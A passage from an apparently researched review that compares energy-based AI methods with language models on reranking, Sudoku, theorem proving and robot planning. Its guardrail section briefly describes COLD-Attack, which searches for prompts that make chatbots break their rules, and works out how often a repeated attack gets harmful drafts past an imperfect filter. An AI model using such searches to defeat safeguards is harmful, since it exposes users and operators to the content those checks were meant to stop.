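Reward models can also be small without an energy function. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) built ordinary reward models with as few as 400 million parameters that rivalled models more than 175 times larger at judging reasoning and safety. The quality of the language model writing the answers can matter more than the quality of the reward model judging them. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a language model specialised in mathematics reached 96.9% on GSM8K and 86.5%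 on MATH when an ordinary reward model chose among only eight of its answers to each problem.

The residual form has one advantage over best-of-N because it keeps the language model's probability in the calculation. Suppose one draft in 1,000 has a flaw, and the judge wrongly gives it an energy 2 lower than all the others. Best-of-N returns the flawed draft 0.8% of the time with eight drafts, 23% of the time with 256, and almost always with 10,000. Reweighting multiplies the flawed draft's chance by about seven, so it appears about 0.7% of the time however many drafts there are. EORM lacks this protection because it picks the draft with the lowest energy.

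The word "energy" is mainly a common way to describe methods that people developed separately. Dai and Du treat choosing among finished answers, searching through partial ones and refining a single draft as different ways to minimise the same energy. Fine-tuning fits the combined energy in advance, as reinforcement learning does for whole replies, so the computation happens once, in training, instead of for every question.

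### Adjusting hidden thoughts

Picking from a list of candidates doesn't use the slope of the energy function. Chen, Cui and colleagues use the slope by working on vectors instead of words. A small assistant model produces a few "thought" vectors for each question. Three steps, each with a little random noise, move these vectors toward lower energy. A frozen language model then takes them as extra input and writes its reasoning and answer as usual. The energy function is a small network, which keeps the second-order gradients described earlier practical to compute.

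The proper baseline is SoftCoT, an earlier method that uses the same kind of thought vectors without an energy function. With one chain of thought on Llama 3.1 8B, adding the energy function raised GSM8K accuracy from 81.0% to 85.3%. Average accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 70.5% to 72.5%.

When the team sampled ten chains per question, the advantage disappeared, and both methods averaged 76.9%. Ten plain chains with no thought vectors averaged 75.7%, calculated from the paper's five individual scores. The paper gives this average as 68.2%, which repeats the single-chain figure. The energy function therefore replaces some sampling but doesn't improve accuracy as much as sampling ten chains does. On a newer model, Qwen3 8B, about four fifths of the total gain over SoftCoT came from one benchmark of algebra questions, where accuracy rose from 75.0% to 86.0%. Scores on the other four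 benchmarks rose by about a point or less.

### Can an energy function control a language model?

LeCun wants systems to minimise guardrail objectives every time they act, and the residual form lets an autoregressive model do this. A developer can write the guardrail as an energy, draw several replies, and reject or downweight those that violate the guardrail. Writing one token at a time therefore does not rule out run-time checks.

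The first section combined two requirements by adding their energies. Dai and Du also show how to express "or" and "not", using an energy of 0 when a text meets a condition and a large constant C when it doesn't:

- **A or B:** take −log(exp(−E_A) + exp(−E_B)), which is low if either energy is low.
- **B but not A:** take E_B − E_A + C.

With C = 10, a French reply (B) that mentions no prices (not A) has an energy of 0 − 10 + 10 = 0. A French reply that mentions prices has an energy of 0 − 0 + 10 = 10.

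Drafting and rejecting works poorly when the language model almost never produces an acceptable reply. COLD decoding, which Lianhui Qin and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches for one directly. It represents a whole passage as continuous scores over the vocabulary and adds up energies for fluency and for each requirement. It then adjusts the scores to lower the total energy, adding a little noise, and converts the result into words. This lets a requirement at the end of a passage, such as a fixed closing sentence, influence the beginning. In 2024 Xingang Guo, Qin and other colleagues adapted the method into COLD-Attack, which searches for fluent prompts that make a chatbot break its rules.

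The main difficulty is that a learned energy function can assign low energy to a text the developer didn't want. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) altered the inputs to reward models that were choosing among mathematics solutions, and concluded that their scores depend more on a solution's structure and flow than on comprehension of the problem. An energy function can also inherit the faults of its training signal. *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking* (2022) trains one to rank summaries as an automatic quality metric would, so it will probably overrate the same summaries that the metric overrates.

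Searching harder for low-energy text makes an energy function's errors a bigger problem. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a classifier trained to spot machine-written text was not robust to random changes in the text. Language models rarely produce the kind of errors these changes introduce, so an energy function that only chooses among a model's drafts is partly protected. LeCun's design would follow the energy's slope freely and lack this protection, so its guardrails would need to be more accurate than a filter on ordinary replies.

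Minimising total energy also does not guarantee that a system follows every rule built into the energy function. If revealing a private address adds 10 to the energy but completing the task that requires it subtracts 12, the lowest-energy reply reveals the address. A developer can avoid this by rejecting every reply that breaks the rule, but the system must then refuse whenever no draft passes. The filter can also make mistakes. If it misses one harmful reply in 1,000, an attacker who gets the system to produce 1,000 different harmful drafts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

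A program can check some rules exactly, such as a payment limit or a list of approved email recipients, and enforce them as strictly on a language model as on an energy-based planner. A rule such as "don't help anyone make a weapon" needs a learned judge that understands the text, and both designs depend on how well it learned to do so.

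## Do energy-based models reason better on puzzles?

A small energy-based model now beats similar networks that have no energy function on Sudoku, with fewer parameters, though another small network without an energy function does even better. On other puzzles, the energy-based model's lead is smaller or has another explanation. The best-known demonstration, which compared a commercial energy-based model with chatbots, is weak evidence because the systems differed in almost every way.

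### Kona's Sudoku demonstration

In January 2026, Logical Intelligence, whose technical research board LeCun chairs, released a live online demonstration of its model Kona 1.0. Visitors enter a Sudoku or load a random hard one, and Kona solves it alongside several leading language models. Kona drafts a whole grid, then uses the grid's energy, which is high if the grid breaks a rule, to find and change the wrong parts. In the company's launch announcement, its founder Eve Bodnia said Kona showed "the first credible signs of AGI", meaning AI that can reason across domains.

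After about a week, the company published the results in Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026):

| | Kona | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 96.2% | 2% |
| Time per puzzle | 0.313 seconds on average | Usually over 30 seconds |
| Total cost | About $4 of GPU time | About $11,000 of API calls |

The $4 covers nearly 13,000 solved puzzles. The language models compared with Kona included DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best of them, GPT-5.2, scored 6.9%.

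The company switched off code execution for all the models because, according to its demo page, *KONA 1.0*, public language models would otherwise "cheat" by running a brute-force search in Python. Such a program tries digits, backtracking whenever the grid breaks a rule, and it solves every valid Sudoku. The task doesn't require a learned model. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (2026) points out that a Sudoku's rules and clues allow only one answer, so an exact constraint solver will find it. Banning code makes sense for testing what a model can work out unaided, but someone who wanted the answers would let the language model write the program, which would do better than Kona's 96.2%.

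The company also compared a specialised model with general-purpose ones. It did not fine-tune the language models on Sudoku because it thought this would test memorised patterns and not reasoning. It says it did not train Kona on solved puzzles either, and that in a separate experiment the model learned the rules from grids with half the solution hidden. It has published little else about Kona's size, data or training. According to TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a write-up of an interview with the company's strategy chief, an energy-based model learns from a dataset specific to its task. So Kona presumably had Sudoku-specific training that the language models lacked.

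Visitors could enter their own puzzles, so the 96.2% does not come from a fixed test set that other researchers could rerun. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of Kona.

Logical Intelligence nevertheless drew the broad conclusion that more compute would not fix the language models' failure, which it called "an inherent structural limitation on autoregressive language models".

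### Later language models on Sudoku

For a few months, other tests also found the failure the company had reported. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested six models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Sudoku was among the hardest tasks, and only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro had any success on it, and only at the easiest level.

Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, used Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of puzzles chosen because they need long chains of deduction. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved none of 200. In October the team tried newer models on 50 of the puzzles, without tools:

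| Model | Solved | Average tokens per puzzle | Average cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 28,336 | $1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 50,794 | $1.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 18,797 | $0.19 |

With 50 puzzles, each score has a margin of error of about 13 points. The April and October runs may also have allowed the models different amounts of thinking. Even so, models that write one token at a time went from solving none of a very hard set to solving about half, so their earlier failure was not inherent to writing that way. Besides wrong answers, the remaining failures include 14 puzzles on which Claude Opus 5.5 reached its 100,000-token limit and six on which Astra's call ended in a provider error. Astra solved 34 of its other 44 puzzles.

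Time limits probably hurt the language models in the Kona demonstration, where they gave a wrong answer or timed out within 90 seconds. In October, the models had up to an hour.

Results on other puzzles are similar to those on Sudoku. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on 20 kinds of logic puzzle. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of them, and OpenAI's o3 solved 3% in early 2025. Scores rose steeply from about November 2025, with the GPT-5 family and other reasoning models.

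Language models also do better when a separate program checks their work. *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and two open models on pictures of Sudokus. The models did best when they filled in the whole board, got feedback from a constraint solver and tried again. This loop resembles Kona's, but an exact program checks the board and a language model revises it.

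The difference in cost remains large. Kona cost about 0.03 cents per solved puzzle, and the October language models cost roughly 600 to 4,600 times as much. Other small specialised networks are also cheap to run, as shown later in this section.

### Aleph and the PutnamBench score

Logical Intelligence has a second, better-documented product called Aleph, which coordinates calls to reasoning models and other tools. It constructs mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean, in three stages:

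1. A reasoning model breaks the statement into smaller ones.
2. A reasoning model writes possible proofs of each, and Lean accepts or rejects them.
3. If some pieces remain unproved, Aleph revises the plan and tries again.

Its best-known result is on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a very hard North American undergraduate competition. Aleph solved 668 of them (99.4%). In 15 of those, the formal statement was false as written, so Aleph gave counterexamples and suggested corrections, and the benchmark's maintainers checked both.

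This result does not appear to involve Kona. Logical Intelligence says it paired Aleph with GPT-5.2 and that Aleph's reasoning models are "currently standard LLMs". The announcement lists connecting Aleph to Kona under "What's next". In May 2026, the company described Kona as still in alpha release in *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026).

Earlier publicity gave a different impression. In December 2025 the company announced that Aleph had solved 76% of the benchmark, with the phrase "Shift Beyond Large Language Models" in the headline. The release, as published by SpaceDaily, contrasted language models with token-free models that search for correct solutions. A few days earlier, Lean users had tried to work out how Aleph worked in the forum thread *Aleph Prover by Logical Intelligence* (Jiang, 2025), where one replied that the company had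 mentioned only non-autoregressive energy-based models.

The spending limits also suggest that Aleph relied on commercial models. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, the first run allowed up to $100 per problem. A second run on the 172 unsolved problems, with a $300 limit and a preference for more expensive models, solved another 137. So the PutnamBench score is good evidence that language models can prove theorems when an exact checker tests each step, but it is not evidence for energy-based reasoning.

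### Small networks that loop

Better evidence on whether an energy function helps comes from comparing small networks that train on the same puzzles and differ in fewer ways. Most are recurrent reasoners, which keep a hidden state that represents their current guess, typically with one vector per grid cell. They apply a few layers to this state, feed the result back into the same layers, and repeat this many times before producing an answer. Applying two layers 50 times takes as many sequential steps as a 100-layer network, with a fiftieth of the weights.

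Guan Wang and colleagues started the recent interest in 2025 with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and two hidden states. The model updates the first state, a kind of scratchpad, several times for each update of the second, which holds the answer. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) then got better results with a two-layer network of 5 to 7 million parameters. Training for both models compares the current answer with the correct one at intervals, so the network learns from its intermediate answers as well as its final one.

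Neither model has an energy function. The layers output the next hidden state directly, and a separate small component learns when to stop. Both models are deterministic, so a model that gets a puzzle wrong will get it wrong every time. Later versions add randomness, which lets a program make several attempts and choose between them.

Yilun Du and colleagues had already developed an energy-based version of the same idea. Their 2022 method, IREM, learned an energy function over candidate answers and improved an answer by adjusting it to lower its energy. Its 2024 successor, IRED, used a sequence of energy landscapes and trained them with a method borrowed from diffusion models. Du also co-authored the papers on the Energy-Based Transformer and the newest model in this line, the Energy-Based Reasoner.

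### How an Energy-Based Reasoner solves a Sudoku

An Energy-Based Reasoner, which Chen and colleagues introduced in November 2026, uses the same kind of two-layer network as TRM but turns its output into a single number. To solve a Sudoku, it does the following:

1. It starts with a random hidden state, consisting of 256 numbers for each of the 81 cells.
2. The network takes in the state and the puzzle's clues and outputs an energy for each cell. The total is the energy of the state.
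3. The program adds a little random noise, moves the state a step down the slope of the energy, and rescales it so that its numbers stay in a fixed range.
4. It repeats the third step in rounds of 21, up to 64 rounds, and stops early if the slope becomes nearly flat.
5. A simple readout converts the final state into digits.
6. If the program makes several attempts from different random starts, it keeps the one with the lowest energy.

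The model applies its energy function to the hidden state and produces digits only at the end, whereas Kona and the Energy-Based Transformer score a grid of digits.

The training loss compares the decoded digits with the correct ones, which requires second-order gradients, as for the Energy-Based Transformer. A second term in the loss makes a flat slope a useful signal. The program measures how much the state changed per step, as a fraction of its size, and converts this into a score:

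score = σ((0.25 − change) / 0.05)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the state changes by 10% per step, the score is 0.95, and if it changes by 40%, the score is 0.05. Training pushes the score towards 1 when the answer is right and towards 0 when it is wrong.

### Results on Sudoku and mazes

Each model was trained on 1,000 Sudokus, plus variants made by relabelling digits and rearranging the grid. The test set has 422,786 puzzles, and an answer counts as correct only if all 81 cells are right. In Maze-Hard, the other main test, the model must find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze. There are 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing. The numbers in brackets are attempts per puzzle.

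| Model | Parameters | Sudoku, one attempt | Sudoku, several attempts | Maze-Hard, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4% | – | 85.3% |
| GRAM | 10 million | 86.6% | 96.1% (20) | – |
| Equilibrium Reasoners | 5–7 million | 93.0% | 99.8% (128) | – |
| Looped Flows | 5–7 million | 97.9% | 99.3% (5) | 86.7% |
| Energy-Based Reasoner | 1.8 million | 99.4% | 99.9% (5) | 87.4% |

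The other models in the table also run in loops, but they don't descend an energy function. GRAM takes random paths through its hidden states, Equilibrium Reasoners trains the network so that its state settles at a solution, and Looped Flows treats each update as removing noise.

The Energy-Based Reasoner solves more Sudoku puzzles than Looped Flows or TRM. In a single attempt, it fails on about 2,500 of the test puzzles, compared with about 8,900 for Looped Flows. Chen and colleagues took the other models' scores from those models' original papers, where the models ran for different lengths of time. But the Energy-Based Reasoner also does better than TRM when both use about 0.41 trillion operations per puzzle, solving 98.7% compared with TRM's 83.6%. Even with 20 times as much computation, TRM solves only 92.1%.

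The headline claim that the model needs 345 times less inference compute than the next-best model is less informative, because the next-best model, Equilibrium Reasoners, used a lot of compute to gain the last few points of accuracy. It made 128 attempts of 64 rounds each, which takes about 210 trillion operations per puzzle.

Stopping early cut the energy-based model's average number of rounds from 64 to 5.6, with no loss of accuracy. This is better evidence than the Energy-Based Transformer results that an energy can control how much computation a problem gets. Choosing the attempt with the lowest energy was also nearly as accurate as choosing with the answer key.

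On Maze-Hard, the Energy-Based Reasoner's lead over Looped Flows is smaller than the variation between training runs. This is partly because the benchmark accepts only one labelled path even when several are equally short. If any shortest path counts, the model scores 94.1%.

On mazes, the version that worked on Sudoku learned to give path cells negative energy, so a long detour could have a lower total energy than the shortest route. Chen and colleagues fixed this by forcing every cell's energy to be at least zero. They could detect the fault because the task has a known right answer, which may not be true of many of the industrial problems that interest Logical Intelligence.

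### Replacing the energy with a learned update

Chen and colleagues also tested what each part of the model contributes on Sudoku, using a single training run per version:

| Version | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-Based Reasoner with one search path in training | 98.96% | 99.79% |
| Network outputs the next state directly | 60.05% | 76.59% |
| Fixed step size | 97.59% | 99.39% |
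| Separate learned stopping component | 92.42% | 95.56% |
| No training to settle on right answers | 45.32% | 63.12% |

The second row is the most direct test so far of whether an energy function helps. Replacing descent with a directly learned update, while keeping everything else the same, cut accuracy from 99% to 60%.

But the figure overstates the benefit. The other settings, such as the noise, the rescaling and the stopping rule, came from a model designed around energy descent, and a direct update may need different ones. TRM also updates its state directly and solves 87.4%, though with about three times as many parameters. A direct update needs no backward pass, so each step takes less computation, and the control may have had less compute overall. A fairer control would have its own tuning and an equal compute budget.

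In the last row, the model with an energy but without the term that rewards settling on right answers did worse than the version without an energy. Chen and colleagues suggest that it overfits when nothing else trains it to stop.

Results are similar on puzzles that can have several solutions, such as N-Queens, where the model must complete a chessboard so that no queen attacks another. On 8 × 8 boards, the full Energy-Based Reasoner solved 100%, but an earlier version solved 65.4%, about the same as TRM's 66.8%. The improvement came from a change in the training target that doesn't require an energy function. The full version compares each attempt with the nearest valid solution, while the earlier one compared every attempt with a single fixed solution.

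The energy-based model finds a wider variety of solutions than GRAM. On 10 × 10 boards, its 20 attempts found 92% of the solutions they could have found, against 57.5% for GRAM. On graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, it made no errors. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* reports that a two-line routine reproduces the target answers for both tasks, which makes high accuracy less impressive but doesn't affect the result on variety.

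Chen and colleagues acknowledge that second-order gradients add computation and that training with several search paths did not improve results on mazes, possibly because there were so few mazes to learn from. They have tested only structured puzzles and leave open whether the method would work for larger models or more general reasoning.

### A better Sudoku solver without an energy

Davis and colleagues' Lattice Deduction Transformer (LDT) has 800,000 parameters and solves 99.99% of the Sudoku-Extreme test set. It is a looping network, but its memory between steps is a list of the digits still possible in each cell, like a human solver's pencil marks. At each step, the network crosses out digits it predicts are impossible. If it gets stuck, it guesses a digit in one cell, and if it detects a contradiction, it restarts from the original puzzle.

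A program runs 64 of these searches in parallel. Crossing out a correct digit is the worst mistake because the search can't restore it without a restart, so training penalises this eight times as heavily as leaving an impossible digit in place. As a result, LDT gave only four wrong answers in 1.27 million test attempts. In every other failure, it gave no answer.

LDT took about 13 minutes to train on one GPU and used roughly a hundredth of the Energy-Based Reasoner's training compute. It needs more compute to solve each puzzle, about 1.5 trillion operations against 0.38 trillion for five attempts by the Energy-Based Reasoner. LDT also does better on mazes, solving 99.8% against the Energy-Based Reasoner's 94.1% when any shortest path counts. Davis and colleagues chose their best training checkpoint using the test mazes, which inflates the score, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

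This result shows that, without an energy function, a model can solve Sudoku with near-perfect accuracy and reliably detect when an answer is wrong. It doesn't show that energy is useless, since LDT's list of possible digits suits logic puzzles very well and no one has combined it with an energy.

### When descending the energy made answers worse

*Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) reports a case where the search did harm. The model's encoder network turns a problem into a vector. A planner then builds a chain of vectors, meant to represent reasoning steps, and adjusts them all to lower a learned energy. The energy is low when each vector fits the problem, neighbouring vectors fit each other and the chain has no big jumps. A decoder produces the answer from the last vector.

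In one logic task, the model had to find values for five true-or-false variables that met between three and ten conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Accuracy was about 95% when the decoder read the encoder's vector without any search, and about 56% after the search. The second figure is probably not much better than chance. Johansson defines the score as the share of conditions met, but random values meet seven in eight of them, so 56% is more likely the share of whole problems solved, and random values would solve a little under half.

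Johansson's main explanation is that the decoder had trained only on vectors from the encoder. The search moved the vectors into regions the decoder had never encountered, and the answers got worse the further the vectors moved. The energy was also a poor guide because it was trained to distinguish good chains from copies with random noise added, regardless of whether the decoded answer was right. Searches for different problems ended up in the same low-energy region.

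The other two tasks were no more encouraging. On arithmetic, the energy was almost flat and almost uncorrelated with the size of the error. On shortest paths, the energy fell steadily, but accuracy was between 0% and 3% with or without the search.

Johansson proposes training the decoder on the planner's output as well, and penalising the planner for moving far from the encoder's vector, but has not yet reported results for either fix. The Energy-Based Reasoner avoids the mismatch because it trains its readout and energy together on states that the search reached. The networks in Johansson's experiments were small and simple, so the result raises concerns about one way of training, not about energy descent in general. On the Lex Fridman podcast, LeCun described a design in which a system searches for an abstract representation of the answer and passes it to a separate decoder. That design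 could have the same problem if developers train the two parts separately.

### Energy, iteration and specialisation

Specialisation explains most of the gap between Kona and the language models. TRM, HRM and other looping networks without an energy function also solve a large share of Sudoku-Extreme after training on only 1,000 puzzles. They use less than half a trillion operations per puzzle, which costs a tiny fraction of a cent, as Kona's computation does.

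LDT's specialisation limits it when the puzzle changes. Davis and colleagues tested it on Snowflake Sudoku, a variant made of hexagons that comes in different sizes. After training on small puzzles, LDT solved half of the largest ones and gave wrong answers to another 31%. The language models they tested in October had no special training and solved 96% to 100% of the Snowflake puzzles they received, though those were not necessarily the largest. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark where each task has new rules to infer from a few examples, LDT reached only about 36%. Logical Intelligence's case for Kona in factories and power grids depends on how much work each new problem takes, and a Sudoku demonstration can't measure that.

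Among the small networks, iteration matters most. When Davis and colleagues trained LDT to apply its layers once per step instead of 16 times, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 48%, and four times as much training did not close the gap. They also fine-tuned a language model with 800 million parameters, about 1,000 times LDT's size, to write the solved grid directly. It solved none of 256 test puzzles, even with 32 attempts at each. It did well on easy puzzles with one or two blanks, but on hard ones it had to choose the first missing digit in a single pass. Critics of language models describe this weakness, and chain of thought can get around it, but that takes tens of thousands of tokens per puzzle.

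An energy function adds something beyond iteration. The Energy-Based Reasoner made about 70% fewer single-attempt errors on Sudoku than the best looping network that updates its state directly, with about a third of the parameters. It also used one learned number, the energy, to improve its answer, decide when to stop and choose between attempts, while other models use separate parts for these. Using the energy to choose between attempts matters less for Sudoku, because a few lines of code can check a finished grid perfectly. It would be more useful on problems where no such check exists, but nobody has yet shown that a learned energy is reliable there, and the largest Energy-Based Reasoner has only 7.1 million parameters.

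## Do energy-based world models plan better in physical environments?

Planners that search for low-energy actions have beaten video generators on the same robot tasks, with far less computation. Compared with robot controllers built on language models, they do better on some tasks and worse on others. They are reliable only when the goal is a few steps away, and they do much better on longer tasks if they are given images of the stages in between. Nearly all these planners use a JEPA or a close relative, the kind of world model that LeCun wants in his larger design.

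### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

A JEPA has two encoders and a predictor. One encoder turns the visible part of a scene into a list of numbers that summarizes it. The other does the same for a part the model isn't shown, such as a hidden patch of a video or the next frame. The predictor predicts the second summary from the first. The training loss is the distance between the predicted summary and the real one, so the model never has to generate an image.

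In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict summaries of the hidden parts. They argue that a model can predict the path of a moving object but not the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. A JEPA's encoder can learn to omit such unpredictable details.

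AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) gives the same reason for avoiding generative models, that much sensor data is unpredictable. *DUET-DINO* (2026) adds that reconstructing every pixel takes a lot of computation and can produce physically implausible scenes. But an encoder that discards detail may discard something a task needs. A robot arm can ignore grass but may have to notice a thin cable, and the training loss doesn't distinguish between them.

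### Preventing collapse

A JEPA collapses if both encoders output the same list for every input. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by making the second encoder's weights a slow-moving average of the first's, updated after each training step. No gradient passes through the second encoder, so training can't directly pull the target towards a constant. This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that theorists understand little about why. The procedure doesn't in general minimise any well-defined objective.

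An older alternative, VICReg, adds penalties to the loss. The variance penalty rises when a number in the summary barely changes from one example to the next. The covariance penalty rises when two of the numbers vary together, because the second then adds little information. PLDM, a planner that uses these penalties, has a loss with seven terms, and its training is noisy and hard to tune.

In 2025 Balestriero and LeCun's LeJEPA method introduced a single replacement, a regulariser called SIGReg that pushes the summaries towards a bell-shaped cloud equally wide in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects it onto many random lines (1,024 in LeWorldModel) and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if the projections in every direction match those of the target cloud, the whole cloud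 matches too. A collapsed encoder puts every example at one point, so every projection is a spike and the penalty is high.

Engineers can also train the encoder first and then freeze it. The summaries can't collapse because the targets no longer change, but the planner can't recover anything the encoder left out.

### Is the prediction error an energy?

Assran and colleagues describe planning with V-JEPA 2 as "energy minimization", while Maes and colleagues call nearly the same quantity a cost. Either name fits the broad definition from the 2006 tutorial, because the prediction error is a single number that is low when two things are compatible. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) likewise describes JEPAs as modeling which summaries are compatible.

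The label "energy-based" is open to objection because V-JEPA 2's predictor gives a single prediction for each input, and the energy is the distance from it. Dai and Du showed that ordinary regression is energy-based in the same sense. Such a model can't represent both possibilities when a driver might turn left or right. LeCun's proposal includes a latent variable that would let the model represent several futures. But according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have so far checked one such probabilistic JEPA only in theory and toy experiments.

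Second, the model is not trained to give good plans lower energy than bad ones. The predictor learns what follows an action, and engineers then define the energy that the planner minimises as the distance between a plan's predicted end state and the goal.

An earlier model fits the textbook definition better. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models*, trained a transformer to score how well a predicted future state fits what came before, then improved the prediction by lowering that score. This was the first version of the Energy-Based Transformer. On video, it scaled better than an ordinary transformer in both data and GPU hours, but its image encoder collapsed when trained along with the rest of the model. It also predicted only future frames and text and did not choose actions. LeCun defines a world model as something that lets an agent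 "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). By that definition, the 2024 model was only part of a world model.

### How the robot chooses a movement

To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters, called V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"). It takes the current summary, the position of the robot's hand and an action, and predicts the next summary. An action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. They trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, with no labels for the task or whether the robot succeeded.

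The robot then plans like this:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and a picture of the goal into summaries.
2. The program draws several hundred random sequences of actions.
3. For each sequence, the predictor works out the next summary, then takes its own prediction as input for the one after, until the sequence ends.
4. The energy of the sequence is the distance between the last predicted summary and the goal's summary.
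5. The program keeps the sequences with the lowest energy, draws new ones close to them, and repeats this about ten times.
6. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and starts again.

With z for the current summary, s for the hand's position and P for the predictor, the energy is

E(a₁, …, a_T) = |P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal|

Step 5 is the cross-entropy method. Suppose the hand has to move 6 cm to the right, and the program draws moves of −8, −1, 3, 5 and 9 cm. An accurate predictor would predict that the hand ends up 14, 7, 3, 1 and 3 cm from the goal. The program keeps the best three moves, which average 5.7 cm, and draws the next batch around that value with a smaller spread.

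This search only compares energies and doesn't use their gradients, so the best-known planner from LeCun's programme doesn't use gradient descent, though Assran and colleagues suggest trying it later. In one example, they plotted the energy over a range of single moves. The energy varied smoothly but was lowest for a move of about 5 cm, when the correct move was 10 cm. Planning again after every action makes such errors less serious, because the next action can cover the remaining distance.

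### V-JEPA 2 on two robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a robot controller that maps images and an instruction or goal directly to movements. Octo learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, and here it received goal images. They also compared the planner, in the second laboratory only, with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they retrained on the robot data and used in the same planning loop.

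| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | – | – |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | – | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

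V-JEPA 2-AC matched or beat both baselines on every task. It planned each action in 16 seconds, while Cosmos needed four minutes. A pick-and-place run of 18 actions therefore takes about five minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

Cosmos was so slow that it considered only 80 candidate actions per round, compared with 800 for V-JEPA 2-AC. The success rates therefore show how well each system performed on one graphics card, not which predicts better. Assran and colleagues also believed they were the first to report controlling a robot with Cosmos, so nobody had yet worked out how to do it well.

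V-JEPA 2-AC had other help. For pick-and-place, it received images of the object in the gripper and near its destination, as well as the final goal, and switched between them on a fixed schedule. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer the direction of each movement from the image.

### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel is a much smaller JEPA. Maes, LeCun and colleagues trained its encoder and predictor together from raw images, with SIGReg as the only safeguard against collapse. It has 15 million parameters, trains on one GPU in a few hours and represents each image with 192 numbers. It computes a full plan in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a planner built on a large frozen image encoder.

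They tested it on four simulated tasks. It beat both DINO-WM and PLDM at pushing a T-shaped block into position (Push-T) and at moving a two-jointed arm to a target. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions. Both rivals beat it on the simplest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg hurt performance there, because it pushes the model's representations to spread across 192 dimensions, which is difficult when a scene varies in only a few ways.

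Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LaLa-World*, retested LeWorldModel on five simulated tasks, with the same training data and planning settings for every method. Maes is also an author of this paper, so unfamiliarity with LeWorldModel is unlikely to explain its low score.

| Planner | What it learns to predict | Push-T | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Image tokens, one after another | 31% | 26% |
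| LeWorldModel | Summaries, learned from scratch | 59% | 28% |
| DreamerV3 | Summaries that can also redraw the image | 32% | 30% |
| DINO-WM | Summaries from a pretrained encoder | 66% | 62% |
| JEPA-WMs | Summaries from a pretrained encoder | 69% | 65% |
| LaLa-World | Summaries from a pretrained encoder | 81% | 72% |

On average, LeWorldModel did no better than DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing pixels, or IRIS, which is autoregressive. DreamerV3 clearly beat LeWorldModel on both navigation tasks (40% to 24% and 44% to 24%). This favors the generative approach, especially because DreamerV3 normally learns from rewards and had none here. The planners whose encoders were pretrained on huge image collections scored more than twice as high as the rest, so much of the JEPA planners' advantage in this table may come from the pretraining data.

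*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) is about another possible weakness of JEPA planners. When only a small part of the image moves, the summary may hardly reflect the robot's actions. Every plan would then have about the same energy, so the search would have no basis for choosing one. One possible remedy is an extra training loss that makes the model infer the action taken between two successive summaries.

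*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a JEPA to predict actions as well as future summaries, so the same network can act directly or supply sensible candidate actions to the search. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and it planned 32 times faster. It was competitive with established methods on tasks learned by imitation.

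### A matched test against a generative model

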